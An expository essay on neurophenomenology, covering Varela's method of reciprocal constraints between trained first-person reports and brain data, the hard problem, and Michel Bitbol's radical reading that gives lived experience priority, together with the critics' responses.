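# Neurophenomenology and Bitbol's claim about what altered states reveal

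## What is neurophenomenology, and what was it meant to remedy?

Neurophenomenology is a research programme in the science of consciousness. It pairs descriptions of experience, from people who have trained themselves to observe it, with measurements of their brain activity at the time. The Chilean biologist and neuroscientist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) proposed in 1996 that each kind of evidence should limit and correct the other. He offered this as a remedy for the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why and how physical processes give rise to experience.

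Charles Laughlin, John McManus and Eugene d'Aquili used the word "neurophenomenology" in their 1990 book *Brain, Symbol & Experience*. Varela later adopted it for his programme and gave it the meaning it now usually has. In *Neurophenomenology* (1996), he says that "neuro" is a nom de guerre for everything cognitive science can measure, and that a fuller name such as "neuro-psycho-evolutionary-phenomenology" would have been too long.

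Evan Thompson, a philosopher who wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Varela and Eleanor Rosch, became one of the programme's main defenders after Varela died. Michel Bitbol, a French philosopher of science at the Husserl Archives in Paris, has given it a much more radical reading, in which experience has priority over anything neuroscience describes.

### The hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he first sets aside what he calls the easy problems, such as how a brain integrates information, how people report on their own mental states, and what separates sleep from waking. He guesses that working out the details will take a century or two, but he calls these problems easy because we know what an answer would look like. Each concerns a function, something a system does, and we explain a function by finding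 the mechanism that performs it. For example, a gene is whatever stores and transmits hereditary information, and DNA does that. Someone who accepts this but objects that nobody has explained why DNA is a *gene* has misunderstood the word.

Chalmers argues that experience is different. Suppose neuroscientists had explained how the visual system tells red light from green, how it passes the result on, and how the person comes to say "red". One could still ask why any of this comes with an experience of red, and the question would not rest on a confusion about words. Chalmers uses Joseph Levine's term "explanatory gap" for the distance between the functions and the experience.

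One of Chalmers's test cases resembles something Varela worked on. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that oscillations in the cortex, at roughly 35 to 75 cycles a second, are the basis of consciousness, partly because groups of neurons that oscillate together might bind an object's colour and shape into one percept. Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that the oscillations explain binding, but he asks why binding should come with experience and points out that Crick and Koch had assumed that link from the start.

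Chalmers stops trying to derive experience from physics. He treats it as a basic feature of the world, much as Maxwell added to the basic features that physics recognised, and looks for laws that connect it to physical processes. He calls this position naturalistic dualism. Under one of his proposed linking principles, structural coherence, the structure of experience matches the structure of the information a person can use to report and to control behaviour. For example, the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Someone who knew only about the processing could therefore work out the structure of colour experience, but not everything about it. If you experienced red where I experience green, and all the relations between colours stayed the same, our experiences would differ despite having the same structure. Chalmers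 accepts that structure constrains experience but doesn't capture all of it.

Varela agrees with the first half of Chalmers's paper and rejects the second. He says that experience is irreducible and that no "extra ingredient" in nature will bridge the gap. He thinks the field lacks a way of examining experience, and he turns to Husserl for one.

### What Varela took from Husserl

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. He began from the natural attitude, a stance so ordinary that it is hard to notice. A person looking at a kettle in this attitude assumes that the kettle is really there, that it would be there if nobody looked, and that they are one more thing in the same kitchen.

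The phenomenological reduction, or epoché, suspends this belief. The person stops relying on the belief that the kettle exists, without denying or seriously doubting it, and attends to how the kettle appears: from one side, with a back that is out of view but still experienced as part of it, at the center of attention or at its edge. The word "reduction" misleads almost everyone at first. It is unrelated to reducing the mind to the brain, and Varela warns in a footnote that the two meanings run in opposite directions.

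Husserl also held that consciousness is normally *of* something, a property philosophers call intentionality, or object-directedness. This allows a distinction between what appears (the kettle as seen) and the process of its appearing (the seeing). Drawing on the same tradition, Lutz and Thompson (2003), in *Neurophenomenology*, a paper that shares its main title with Varela's, add that whoever sees a kettle is also tacitly aware of seeing it, without reflecting or forming any judgement. If that is right, a theory of consciousness that covers only the objects of experience omits this awareness, and the reduction can shift attention from the object to an awareness that was already there.

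Husserl would probably have disliked Varela's use of his work. He thought that experience could not take the mathematical form that natural science requires, and he kept phenomenology separate from natural science. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on this dispute, Lutz (2004) reports that Varela and three co-editors answered Husserl in 1999. They argued that newer mathematics, such as the theory of self-organising systems, can describe the shapes of experience, so his objection is largely out of date. The philosopher Dan Zahavi replied in the same issue that Husserl had a second reason, which better mathematics does not address. On this view, phenomenology studies how there comes to be a world for us at all, while natural science takes that world for granted. Varela's 1996 paper mostly avoids this point, but Bitbol addresses it.

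### A method for examining experience

Varela begins with a map of the field as it stood in 1996. He puts at one edge those who, like Patricia Churchland and Crick, expect an account of neurons to replace experience. The functionalists, the largest group, are in the middle. They assemble a theory from separate cognitive capacities and hope that the whole will amount to an account of experience. The "mysterians", including Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn, are opposite them and argue that we lack the means to solve the problem. The last group is motley, as Varela himself says, and includes Chalmers, John Searle and Varela. Its members all take first-hand experience as a basic fact.

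Varela's sharpest complaints are about his own side. Searle insists that the mind exists only from a first-person point of view, but concludes that nobody can observe it, because any observation of a conscious state is that state. Ray Jackendoff, whom Varela classes as a functionalist, still wants experience to constrain computational theories, and hopes that people will settle their disagreements about it in an atmosphere of mutual trust. "Mutual trust indeed!" writes Varela, who wants a method. He bases his on the phenomenological reduction, which he divides into four intertwined aspects.

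Varela calls the first one attitude. The person suspends their habitual beliefs about whatever they are examining and turns their attention from what their thoughts are about to how those thoughts arise. They don't try to stop the flow of thoughts, which Varela considers impossible. In a small exercise, he asks readers to notice the remarks they are probably making to themselves about what "reduction" is and what it reminds them of, let those remarks go, and look towards where they come from.

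If this works, intuition follows. The experience becomes more vivid and less cluttered, and the person then varies it in imagination, asking what could change while it remained the same kind of experience. Geometers do something similar when they imagine stretching a triangle to see which of its properties stay the same. Varela compares the resulting conviction to what a mathematician feels on seeing that a proof is right, and treats this sort of evidence as the standard of truth in phenomenology.

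The first two aspects are private, but the third, invariants, requires the person to put into words, sketches or formulas whatever stayed constant through the variations, so that others can check it against their own experience. Varela adds that these descriptions help to shape the experience they describe, a claim many experimenters would find alarming.

The last aspect is training. The suspended attitude is fragile, and beginners lose it at once. Sustaining it is a skill that takes as long to learn as an instrument or a language, and a casual look at one's own mind is no substitute. Varela concedes that Western phenomenologists had written very little about how to acquire this skill, and he points to Buddhist schools of mindfulness as traditions that had done so. Lutz and Thompson later added some practical detail, describing a repeating cycle in which a person suspends beliefs, redirects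 attention from the object to the experiencing, and stays receptive to whatever turns up before trying to put it into words.

The phenomenological reduction is meant to differ from introspection, which failed as a method in early psychology. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Wilhelm Wundt, Edward Titchener and the Würzburg school asked observers to report on their own mental processes. Their laboratories could not agree, most famously on whether people use visual images when they solve problems. According to Varela, this happened because experimenters told observers what to look for and which distinctions to draw. The reports drifted towards each laboratory's theory, and the debate turned into arguments about authority. Everyone involved remained in the natural attitude. The reduction should have the opposite effect, because people suspend their ideas of what they ought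 to find.

The aims do differ, but whether the results differ depends on whether training removes expectations, and Varela offers no data on this. Training might instead install new expectations, since students of a contemplative tradition learn its vocabulary along with its exercises, and by Varela's own account vocabulary shapes experience. Varela answers that no standard exists for what counts as normal experience, so a trained observer has not lost anything authentic (he also denies, in a note, that training uncovers a deeper layer). This addresses the complaint that training distorts the experience being studied. It does not show that two groups with different training would agree, and introspectionism failed because of such disagreements.

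### Reciprocal constraints

Varela sums up the programme in the working hypothesis that phenomenologists' findings about the structure of an experience and cognitive scientists' findings about the processes that accompany it should act as "reciprocal constraints", each narrowing the options for the other. If careful observers agree that an experience has a certain structure, that counts against any proposal about its neural basis that cannot accommodate the structure. A finding about the brain might in turn lead observers to re-examine something they had described too crudely.

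The two sides have equal standing. Varela insists that first-person accounts should help decide whether a neurobiological proposal is valid, not merely supply hints. He limits this demand to cases where brain processes bear directly on experience, which excludes questions such as how neurotransmitters diffuse.

Lutz and Thompson describe how first-person descriptions and brain recordings inform each other in a laboratory. The person actively helps find and describe the stable features of an experience, and the neuroscientist uses those descriptions to sort and interpret the recordings. The analysis then prompts the person to revise the description or notice something they had missed. Lutz and Thompson are more cautious than Varela in two places. They call first-person data a "heuristic" for describing brain dynamics, which is close to the role that Varela had said was too small, and they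 say only that brain data "might eventually" constrain the descriptions. By 2003, then, researchers were using descriptions to interpret brain data, but using brain data to constrain descriptions was still largely a hope, though Lutz and Thompson cite early work on epileptic seizures as an example.

The hypothesis is easier to grasp next to what Varela was rejecting. He takes from Pessoa and colleagues, who had it from D. Teller, a pattern of reasoning that he thinks is everywhere in consciousness science:

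Φ looks like Ψ ⇒ Φ explains Ψ

Φ stands for something neural and Ψ for something in experience. One example comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees them alternately. David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis had found single neurons in monkeys whose activity changed with what the animal perceived, and Crick treated this match almost as an explanation of that aspect of visual consciousness. Varela replies that the arrow between Φ and Ψ leaves all the difficult questions unanswered, including how these cells relate to the rest of the brain's activity and what about them gives rise to an experience. His own programme examines the neural and experiential sides separately before connecting them, and the account of each can then force changes in the other.

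This brings Varela close to Chalmers's principle of structural coherence, as he acknowledges. He calls the principle correct but "fatally incomplete". First, Chalmers writes as if anyone could read off the structure of experience, and offers no method for exploring it. This hardly matters for colour, since psychologists have long mapped colour similarity, but it matters a good deal for the feeling of time passing or of being about to act, and here Varela seems to have the better argument. His second reason is less clear. He says Chalmers adds consciousness to the inventory of the world as an abstract extra term, whereas neurophenomenology preserves the immediacy of experience by including descriptions of it in the scientific account. Yet Varela also calls experience an irreducible level of what exists, and it is not obvious how that differs from adding it to the inventory.

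### The experienced present

Varela's most developed example is the experience of "now". When a listener hears the fourth note of a tune, the third is still there in some sense, as just past; otherwise there would be four sounds and no tune. The listener also anticipates what comes next, which is why a wrong note jolts. Husserl called the hold on the just-past retention and the anticipation protention. Both are part of the present itself rather than separate acts of remembering or predicting, so the present has some duration. *Towards a view from within* (Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a review of Varela's work on consciousness, describes protention as an openness to something happening, without any definite content yet.

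Varela observes that this structure does not fit the time of physics, a line of points without duration, but he thinks it fits neural activity rather well. The neural events that go with a perception or a decision need a minimum time to form, because widely separated groups of neurons have to coordinate. His candidate mechanism is phase-locking, a form of synchrony in which the oscillations of distant groups briefly keep a fixed timing relative to one another. In his fuller treatment, *Present-time consciousness* (1999), the example became a test case for the whole attempt to bring phenomenology into natural science.

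By then Varela distinguished three time scales, on the order of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds, which Lanfranco and colleagues set out. The 0.1-second scale is the shortest interval at which people can tell events apart; two lights that flash closer together usually look simultaneous. The 1-second scale is that of a single act of consciousness, such as seeing a face, and Varela placed large-scale synchrony at this scale. At the 10-second scale, such moments are linked into a longer stretch that a person can put into words as part of their own story. He proposed no neural mechanism for this last scale.

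Varela and Thompson describe the best-known evidence in *Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind*, which Thompson finished after Varela's death. In 1999 Rodriguez, Varela and others showed people stark black-and-white pictures that most viewers recognise as faces when upright but see as meaningless blotches when upside down. Viewers pressed a button to say whether they had seen a face, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When they saw a face, rhythms in the gamma band (very roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second) synchronised across distant brain regions between 200 and 260 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Synchrony then fell well below its starting level, reaching its lowest point at about 500 milliseconds. It rose again at about 700 milliseconds, around the time of the button press, whether or not the person had seen a face. Varela and Thompson suggest that the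 drop is an active uncoupling, which ends one moment of experience and clears the way for the next. They also say that the evidence is correlational, since nobody had altered synchrony to see whether experience changed.

Phenomenology is supposed to constrain neuroscience here by ruling out some candidates for the neural basis of "now". An instantaneous brain state cannot be that basis, because the experienced present has duration. The neural process must also retain the just-past and give way to a successor. Varela says gamma synchrony should be judged partly by whether it makes sense of first-person accounts of duration. In return, neuroscience adds details that phenomenological description leaves open. It supplies a scale of about one second, which Husserl never singled out, and the uncoupling between synchronised states gives a trained observer a possible break to look for in what feels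 like a continuous stream.

Varela went further and tried to say what retention is in neural terms. As Barry Dainton explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*, the idea is that the brain behaves like a complex dynamical system, whose state at any moment depends on the path it took to get there. The past therefore shapes the present state without the brain having to store a picture of it, much as a skier's position and speed at one gate reflect the earlier turns. Varela thought this removed the paradox of how something past can still be present in retention.

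The philosopher Rick Grush objects that traces of the past in a brain state do not show that the *experience* bears such traces. Someone has to explain why a feature of the neural process should also be a feature of the experience. He adds that if being shaped by one's past were enough for Husserlian retention, every physical system in the universe would have it. Dainton agrees with Grush on the first point, and it is hard to see how Varela could avoid the objection. Varela infers that retention consists in the brain's trajectory because the two resemble each other, which looks very much like the Φ-and-Ψ inference he had criticised in Crick. *Neurofenomenología del tiempo según Francisco Varela* (2013) raises a related worry that all three of Varela's scales measure clock time, so the match does not extend to time as someone lives through it.

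The neural half of the example has also weakened. Lanfranco and colleagues, who admire Varela, report that researchers no longer regard gamma synchrony as the specific mechanism of consciousness. It also occurs under anaesthesia, during epileptic seizures and in non-REM sleep. When experimenters separated attention from visibility, synchrony at the higher gamma frequencies tracked what people attended to, whether or not they saw it, and only synchrony in the middle of the band tracked what they saw. Synchrony may still matter for communication between brain regions, and Varela could reasonably say that a research programme ought to survive the loss of one mechanism. But although phenomenology suggested where to look in this case, the evidence against the mechanism came from ordinary experiments and clinical recordings. Refined descriptions of how people experience the present played no part,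 and Husserl's account of retention was unaffected.

### A remedy, and an objection

Varela might not have been much troubled by that, since he promised little about mechanisms. He says his case studies prove nothing and only illustrate what the exchange between the two sides could be like. He imagines a colleague asking what the method adds to cognitive science that we don't already know, and replies that expecting completely new insights into mechanisms would miss the point. He thinks the method yields some interesting ideas about mental life, but that its main strength is giving an account in which people can recognise their own experience.

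Varela offers what his subtitle calls a "methodological remedy", not a theory of why experience exists. In his conclusion, he redefines "hard" to refer to the difficulty of training people in a new way of exploring experience and of changing a scientific community's habits so that it accepts the results. He wanted every good student of consciousness to master phenomenological description, and journals to change their refereeing standards to match.

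This can look like a change of subject to a reader interested in the hard problem. Bayne (2004), in *Closing the gap?*, raised this doubt from the side of analytic philosophy, complaining that neurophenomenologists' aims were still obscure. As Lutz summarises his argument, the programme is inconsistent because it treats experience as an autonomous realm, irreducible to anything else, yet hopes to explain the causal principles at work in conscious activity. If experience is autonomous, even an excellent correlation between trained reports and brain rhythms doesn't explain why those rhythms come with experience, and the explanatory gap remains where Chalmers left it. If the correlations do explain experience, then experience is reducible, which contradicts the programme's starting claim.

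Lutz and Thompson had already sketched a reply, which separates two problems that people often conflate. They use "the hard problem" for the metaphysical question of whether experience could be derived from physical nature. The explanatory gap concerns knowledge and method, namely how scientists should relate what people say about their experience to what instruments record. Neurophenomenology addresses the explanatory gap, which it aims to bridge rather than close by reduction. Lutz and Thompson decline to answer the hard problem on its own terms because they think a question that sets a purely subjective mind against a purely objective nature is badly framed.

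Varela's text supports much of this. He writes of reframing the hard problem rather than solving it in its original setting, and of finding "meaningful bridges between two irreducible phenomenal domains". This is a good defence against the charge that he tried to close the gap and failed. But he also calls neurophenomenology a "natural solution" that lets us move beyond the hard problem in the same pages, so a reader could reasonably think he was claiming to solve it.

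The defence does not answer one version of the complaint, because positing two irreducible domains with bridges between them still leaves a gap. *Never Mind the Gap* makes this objection on behalf of philosophers who deny that the phenomenal and the physical are distinct. For them, Varela's non-reductionism assumes the hard problem it was meant to dissolve. *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* likewise objects that some versions of the programme take unreduced experience for granted.

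Thompson answered by looking for common ground beneath the two domains. In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) connects neurophenomenology with Varela's earlier biological idea of autopoiesis, the self-production of living things, and argues that life already straddles the line between mental and physical. In a footnote to their joint paper, Varela and Thompson even favour a biological "dual aspect theory", on which mental and physical properties are two irreducible aspects of one living animal. This is a metaphysical position, distantly related to Chalmers's double-aspect view of information, which Varela had mocked. It may be right, but trained reports and EEG recordings did not establish it, and a reader could accept the whole method while rejecting the theory.

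In *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness*, Bitbol (2021) holds that Varela meant from the outset to dissolve the hard problem. Bitbol's own radical version of neurophenomenology puts lived experience ahead of the brain and every other object that science describes. He also claims that some altered states, such as deep meditation, reveal a way of being that ordinary experience hides. This raises the questions of whether reports of such states can constrain a theory of consciousness and whether they can show anything about what exists.

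## How does Bitbol's radical version differ from the usual one?

Most studies called neurophenomenology use reports of experience to find or interpret patterns in brain data. Bitbol accepts that the programme can do this, but he thinks Varela had a much more ambitious aim. Bitbol holds that science does not have to find a place for experience in the world, because scientists already start from experience whenever they make a claim, including a claim about brains.

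### Three ways to read the programme

Bitbol (2015), in a review of Thompson's book *Waking, Dreaming, Being*, distinguishes three versions of neurophenomenology. In the minimal version, neuroscience takes priority, and researchers use reports of experience to interpret brain recordings and work out what various brain processes do. The mild version gives descriptions of experience and brain data equal standing and uses each to constrain the other, without taking a position on which is more basic. Bitbol thinks Thompson's approach mostly fits this version. In the radical version, lived experience comes first, and brain science is one of the activities that go on within it.

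These versions are easiest to tell apart when a report and a brain recording disagree. Suppose an experienced meditator says on waking that she was aware all night, without thoughts or any sense of self, including during a stretch the technician scored as deep, dreamless sleep. A minimal neurophenomenologist trusts the recording and attributes the report to a false memory, or at best treats it as a clue about where to look for an unusual brain pattern. A mild one interviews the meditator again, searches the recording for something the standard scoring ignores, and is prepared to revise the interpretation of either.

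On the radical reading, the recording cannot settle the matter. Bitbol says that neuroscience should have no authority to decide what is real and what is deceptive in our experience, and that electrical recordings are "of little help" in deciding whether awareness persists in deep sleep. He looks instead to what trained people can describe as they wake. He also says that people often misinterpret their experiences, so a radical researcher could still doubt that the meditator's impression on waking dates from the night. But she would presumably have to resolve that doubt with better descriptions, and it isn't clear how much of Varela's reciprocal constraint would then remain.

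Claire Petitmengin, who has worked with Bitbol on methods of interviewing people about their experience, draws a similar distinction but recognises only two versions. In *Enaction as a lived experience*, she says that mild neurophenomenology correlates descriptions of experience with neural recordings and judges the validity of those descriptions by objective criteria. Radical neurophenomenology studies how the sense of being a subject facing an object forms within experience, and judges descriptions by the process that produced them. She holds that the separation between subject and object disappears in the earliest phase of a perception or an idea, and that tiny inner acts then recreate the separation from moment to moment. In her view, only the radical version dissolves the hard problem, because the person experiences the problem dissolving.

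### Why experience is supposed to come first

Bitbol's fullest argument, in *Is Consciousness primary?* (2008), predates these labels. He uses "consciousness" for immediate experience, whether or not it includes self-awareness, and applies to it Wittgenstein's remark that sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either". On his view, experience, unlike an object, can't be separated from the situation in which we meet it. It is the fact that anything appears at all, rather than one appearance among others, such as the redness of an apple.

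He then uses the history of temperature to describe how people arrive at objective knowledge. At first they judged how hot things were by touch and by signs such as the colour of heated metal or the boiling of a liquid. They barely distinguished heat from temperature, or either from the feeling of hotness. Someone who said "this liquid is hot" was offering evidence that others could dispute. Over time, investigators picked out the observations they could agree on. They fixed a scale by the freezing and boiling of water, and read thermometers instead of feeling with the hand. Physicists eventually explained why touch misleads, and "I feel hot" became a merely subjective statement that no thermometer could refute.

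Bitbol concludes that objectivity is what remains once people have removed from experience everything on which they can't agree. They keep a stable structure, ideally a mathematical one. Experience is still there, since somebody has to read the thermometer and follow the theory, but people forget that the structure came from experience and try to explain experience with it. He thinks this is backwards. In the 2015 review he adds that reality is what is "given and manifest", whereas we constitute objectivity by extracting what stays the same, so he warns against mistaking objectivity for reality.

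The history is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on that definition of reality. A scientific realist can accept every step of the story and say that people came to agree about temperature because things have temperatures. The example also weakens the radical reading of the sleep case. Bitbol points out that researchers relied on people's reports to learn which brain recordings indicate unconsciousness, so the recordings' authority comes from reports. But people now use thermometers to correct touch, even though they first trusted thermometers partly on the basis of touch, and recordings could correct reports in the same way.

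Another of Bitbol's arguments in the same paper concerns what science can describe. Scientific concepts are relational. Electric charge, for example, is defined by how charged things affect one another. Following Husserl, he says that an experience isn't relational. Tomorrow I might learn that the kettle I saw was a cardboard cut-out, but nothing I learned could show that I wasn't having an experience when I saw it. He doubts that any set of relations could add up to something given in this absolute way.

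Bitbol's example is colour. Physicists matched colours to wavelengths of light. Physiologists improved the match with three types of cone cell in the retina, then with columns of cells in the visual cortex, and then with area V4–V8, whose activity fits reported colour more closely. None of this work gives any hint of how firing neurons could produce an experience of red. Bitbol compares scientists who expect the next correlation to explain this with someone who hopes to reach the horizon by walking far enough.

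Chalmers would agree with most of this. He responds by adding experience to the basic features of nature, while Bitbol blames the way scientists built their picture of nature. Because scientists left experience out so that they could agree on the rest, they shouldn't expect to find it in the finished picture.

### What happens to the hard problem

In the natural attitude, we take objects for granted and try to explain experience. Bitbol says the phenomenological reduction reverses this. Experience becomes the starting point, and we have to explain how passing appearances come together into an object, such as a kettle, that we take to exist when nobody is looking. The question of how a brain produces experience doesn't arise. In *Neurophenomenology, an Ongoing Practice of/in Consciousness* (2012), he calls this the "Varelian stance" and says it changes the hard problem from an intellectual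 puzzle into an existential option.

This is why he asks researchers to change themselves. Someone can accept the whole argument and still feel that experience is a strange extra that brains somehow produce. Bitbol thinks only a change in the researcher's own state of consciousness removes that feeling. Sebastjan Vörös and Bitbol similarly argue in *Enacting Enaction* (2017) that self-transformation is both a condition and a result of understanding.

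The demand makes the view awkward to criticise, because Bitbol can always tell a critic who still feels the problem that they haven't changed enough. He admits that the approach may look like a dodge. Training could also stop someone being troubled by a question without answering it. Bitbol has to reply that the question rests on a mistake, and that reply depends on the argument about priority.

### "Contingent upon the brain"

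Thompson writes in *Waking, Dreaming, Being* that near-death experiences are "contingent upon the brain", and that consciousness in general is too. Bitbol doesn't mind the phrase if it only warns against treating consciousness as a separate thing that could exist without the body. He objects that Thompson never writes the converse, that brain processes are contingent on the experiences that accompany them, even though Thompson accepts that mental events influence neural ones. (A lucid dreamer who steers a dream also changes her brain activity.) In the Buddhist idea of dependent origination, which Thompson draws on, the dependence is mutual.

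Bitbol objects more strongly when Thompson says that sentience "depends fundamentally on electrochemical processes" in living cells. He replies that other physical processes might play the same role, and that nobody knows how to test the claim. His own account of the correlation between experience and brain activity starts from having a body. When I decide to raise my arm, I feel the decision and see the arm go up, and I treat these as two appearances of one body. He thinks that matching an experience to a brain scan extends this familiar situation, and isn't evidence that one is fundamental and the other derivative.

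### A metaphysics for an anti-metaphysical programme

Varela offered a remedy instead of a theory, and by 2021 Bitbol thought the programme had lost its audience as a result. Philosophers of mind argue about positions, and Varela hadn't given them one. In *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness*, Bitbol therefore offers a "metaphysical compensation", a picture meant to help people see why no picture could solve the hard problem.

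Bitbol rejects the usual positions by tracing each one to an attitude. Physicalism, he argues, comes from the attitude of people busy pursuing and handling objects. If only objects exist, experience has to be a by-product of some of them. Property dualists, who hold that things have both physical and phenomenal properties, correctly begin with felt experience but then return to the natural attitude and treat experience as one more property of objects. Panpsychists usually do the same with elementary things, attributing some rudimentary experience to them. The 2008 paper adds that it's no easier to see why an atom should have experience than why a brain should. Bitbol also rejects dogmatic idealism, which turns the practice of attending to experience into a doctrine about something like a soul.

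Bitbol spends longer on neutral monism, the view that mind and matter both come from something that is neither. He says it requires a "God's eye viewpoint" above both. He prefers the reflexive monism of the psychologist Max Velmans, who moves back and forth between the world as each of us experiences it and the body as part of that world. But he thinks Velmans still treats the two as symmetrical, and that they seem so only until we notice that we are comparing them from within our own experience, which is one of the two sides.

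Bitbol illustrates the choice with a Klein bottle, a closed surface whose inside runs continuously into its outside. A neutral monist looks at the bottle from a distance and calls the inner surface consciousness and the outer surface the body. A reflexive monist watches an ant crawl from the inside to the outside without turning round. The phenomenologist works out the shape of the surface from the ant's step-by-step report alone. The result may match the shape seen from a distance, but Bitbol warns against concluding that the ant has an inside view of a bottle that exists independently. There may be no bottle except the one the ant reconstructs, just as there is no position outside the universe from which to check.

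The model sets out the options clearly, but it gives no reason to choose the ant's view. A realist will say that the ant's steps fit together so well because there is a bottle. Readers can follow the ant only because Bitbol has shown them a bottle.

Bitbol's positive proposal is a loop, adapted from a 1976 essay in which Varela paired each whole with the process that leads to it. Experience settles into stable objects. Some of these objects are living bodies and brains, and scientists say that experience emerges from the activity of those bodies and brains. This looks absurd, because experience seems to produce its own source. Bitbol makes it less absurd by arguing that brain processes can account for the structure of experience but not for its presence. That is very close to what Chalmers says about structural coherence, although Bitbol refuses to look for psychophysical laws. One of his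 reasons is that nobody can predict the neural correlate of a type of experience before observing it. This isn't very convincing, because gases follow laws even though nobody could have predicted their behavior before measuring any.

Bitbol proposes to "explain" the correlation in the old sense of unfolding it, by drawing out what it lets people do. In neurofeedback, for instance, people learn to alter their own brain activity by watching it on a display. This is a reasonable account of what correlations are useful for, but most people who ask for an explanation want something else.

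### The critics

The sharpest alternative came from the philosophers Michael Kirchhoff and Daniel Hutto, who also want to dissolve the hard problem. Their paper *Never Mind the Gap* charged Varela with assuming the problem he meant to dissolve. They propose that experience is strictly identical with something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. If the phenomenal and the physical were never two things, there is no gap to bridge, and neurophenomenologists can focus on the practical job of using first-person data to guide the analysis of brain recordings.

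Bitbol and Elena Antonova replied in *On the Too Often Overlooked Radicality of Neurophenomenology* that Kirchhoff and Hutto miss how radical Varela was. He wanted a change in our being that would dispel even the sense that there is a problem. But an identity can hold however anyone feels about it, so this doesn't show that Kirchhoff and Hutto are wrong. Two other replies challenge the identity claim more directly. *Identity or Dynamic Structure?* argues that it isn't clear what "identity" means here. *Crossing the Explanatory Gap by Legwork, not by Fiat* (2016) accepts that consciousness and embodied action are the same thing but insists that someone has to explain why. That seems right, because a person who wonders why bodily activity comes with experience will also wonder why it *is* experience.

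The 2021 paper drew objections from people much closer to Bitbol. In *On Becoming Metaphysical*, Depraz (2021), who had worked with Varela, objects to giving Varela's programme a metaphysical counterpart, citing his unambiguous criticism of metaphysics. She also asks why Bitbol tries to rescue the word "explanation" when phenomenologists already have "explicitation", which names both a phenomenological concept and an interview method.

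Nixon, in *Experiential Metaphysics*, finds Bitbol too quick to dismiss rival positions. Bitbol says that panexperientialists, who think experience is present at every level of reality, merely make room for it in the standard concept of nature. Nixon offers a good counterexample in Alfred North Whitehead, who held that reality consists of momentary occasions of experience and that nothing exists apart from the experiences of subjects.

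Two commentators ask where consciousness came from. Bryony Pierce grants that we have direct access only to experience, but suggests, in a view she calls panabstractism, that consciousness might have developed from increasingly complex abstract relations within and between living things. Bitbol's 2008 argument is aimed at this sort of proposal, since he denies that relations could ever amount to experience. Pace Giannotta, in *Panqualityism*, thinks Bitbol is closer to neutral monism than he admits. Pace Giannotta's own version starts from a flow of qualities that nobody yet experiences. When these qualities take on the right structure, they form a subject and its world. He denies that this needs a God's-eye view, because he doesn't claim complete knowledge of the qualities. He also points out that Varela wrote of a "natural biological basis" for lived experience, whereas Bitbol had called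 the question of its physical origin a non-starter.

In *Author's Response*, Bitbol (2021) answers that metaphysics serves here "as a therapy and as a guide, not as a picture". This addresses much of Depraz's worry, though it is in tension with the target paper, where he did promise a picture. It is a weaker reply to Pierce and Pace Giannotta. If Bitbol's metaphysics doesn't describe anything, it doesn't compete with theirs, and one can still ask how conscious beings came to exist.

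### Who inherits Varela?

Bitbol is convinced that Varela was committed to the radical version, even though he ran his laboratory as if he held the mild or minimal one. *The Embodied Mind* presents enaction as the idea that living things bring forth a world of meaning through what they do. In *Enacting Enaction*, Bitbol and Vörös similarly argue that later authors have made this idea less radical, turning it into one more naturalistic theory of knowledge.

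In *Enaction Without Hagiography*, Thompson objects that enaction had three originators, and that Rosch originally drafted one of the passages they quote. He finds it odd to be called "aligned" with conceptions he helped formulate. He also criticizes them for citing none of the later work that has continued the fuller idea, such as Ezequiel Di Paolo's on how organisms make sense of their surroundings and Hanne De Jaegher's on how people do so together. They treat Buddhist philosophy as though it came directly from meditation, a mistake that Thompson says *The Embodied Mind* made too. His main point is that the value of these ideas today doesn't depend on whether they match what Varela thought two decades earlier.

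The two sides disagree less about philosophy than this suggests. Thompson says in the same commentary that naturalism can't account for the conditions that make it possible, a claim Bitbol could have made. Closer to Truth's *Frank, Gleiser, Thompson's The Blind Spot*, a summary of a later book by Thompson and two physicists, describes consciousness and embodiment as forming a "strange loop".

Varela may not have been as radical as Bitbol thinks. Coseru, in *From Phenomenology to First-person Phenomena and Back*, argues that Varela turned phenomenology into a method for collecting first-person data and lost sight of Husserl's larger inquiry into what makes experience possible. If so, Bitbol is restoring something that Varela left out. Froese and Sykes, in *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience*, suggest that the evidence may conflict because Varela fitted his writing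 to his audience. "The Obvious", an unpublished fragment probably from the 1970s, draws openly on Zen and phenomenology, while the 1976 essay, which he first presented to an audience that included leading cyberneticists, mostly hides these influences.

Froese and Sykes also think Varela expected too much from first-person methods. These methods have produced useful findings, but the mind-body problem "remains a considerable challenge". Most studies stay neutral about metaphysics, and it isn't clear how a correlation between reports and brain activity could count against dualism, or against the view that experience has no effects. Froese and Sykes want experiments that show lived experience affects what the body does. Bitbol could reply that he never expected correlations to dissolve the problem, but then the research done in Varela's name gives the radical version very little support.

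### Does experience depend on the brain?

Bitbol's premise is hard to deny, because people have learned everything they know about brains by looking, measuring, reading and thinking, all of which involve experience. But experience could come first in the order of knowledge and still need a brain to exist, just as sight depends on eyes even though people learn about eyes by seeing them.

In 2008 Bitbol called experience primary in three senses: in our lives, in scientific method, and as something that any claim about existence presupposes. He declined to call it ontologically primary, because his arguments were only negative and couldn't support that claim. The summary of the 2021 paper goes further, proposing a "complete reversal of the hierarchy of ontological priorities" between physical objects and consciousness. Pace Giannotta asks which kind of primacy this is. A physicalist can accept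 that experience is primary in knowledge without giving up physicalism, but the claim that it is primary in what exists leads towards the idealism that Bitbol wants to avoid.

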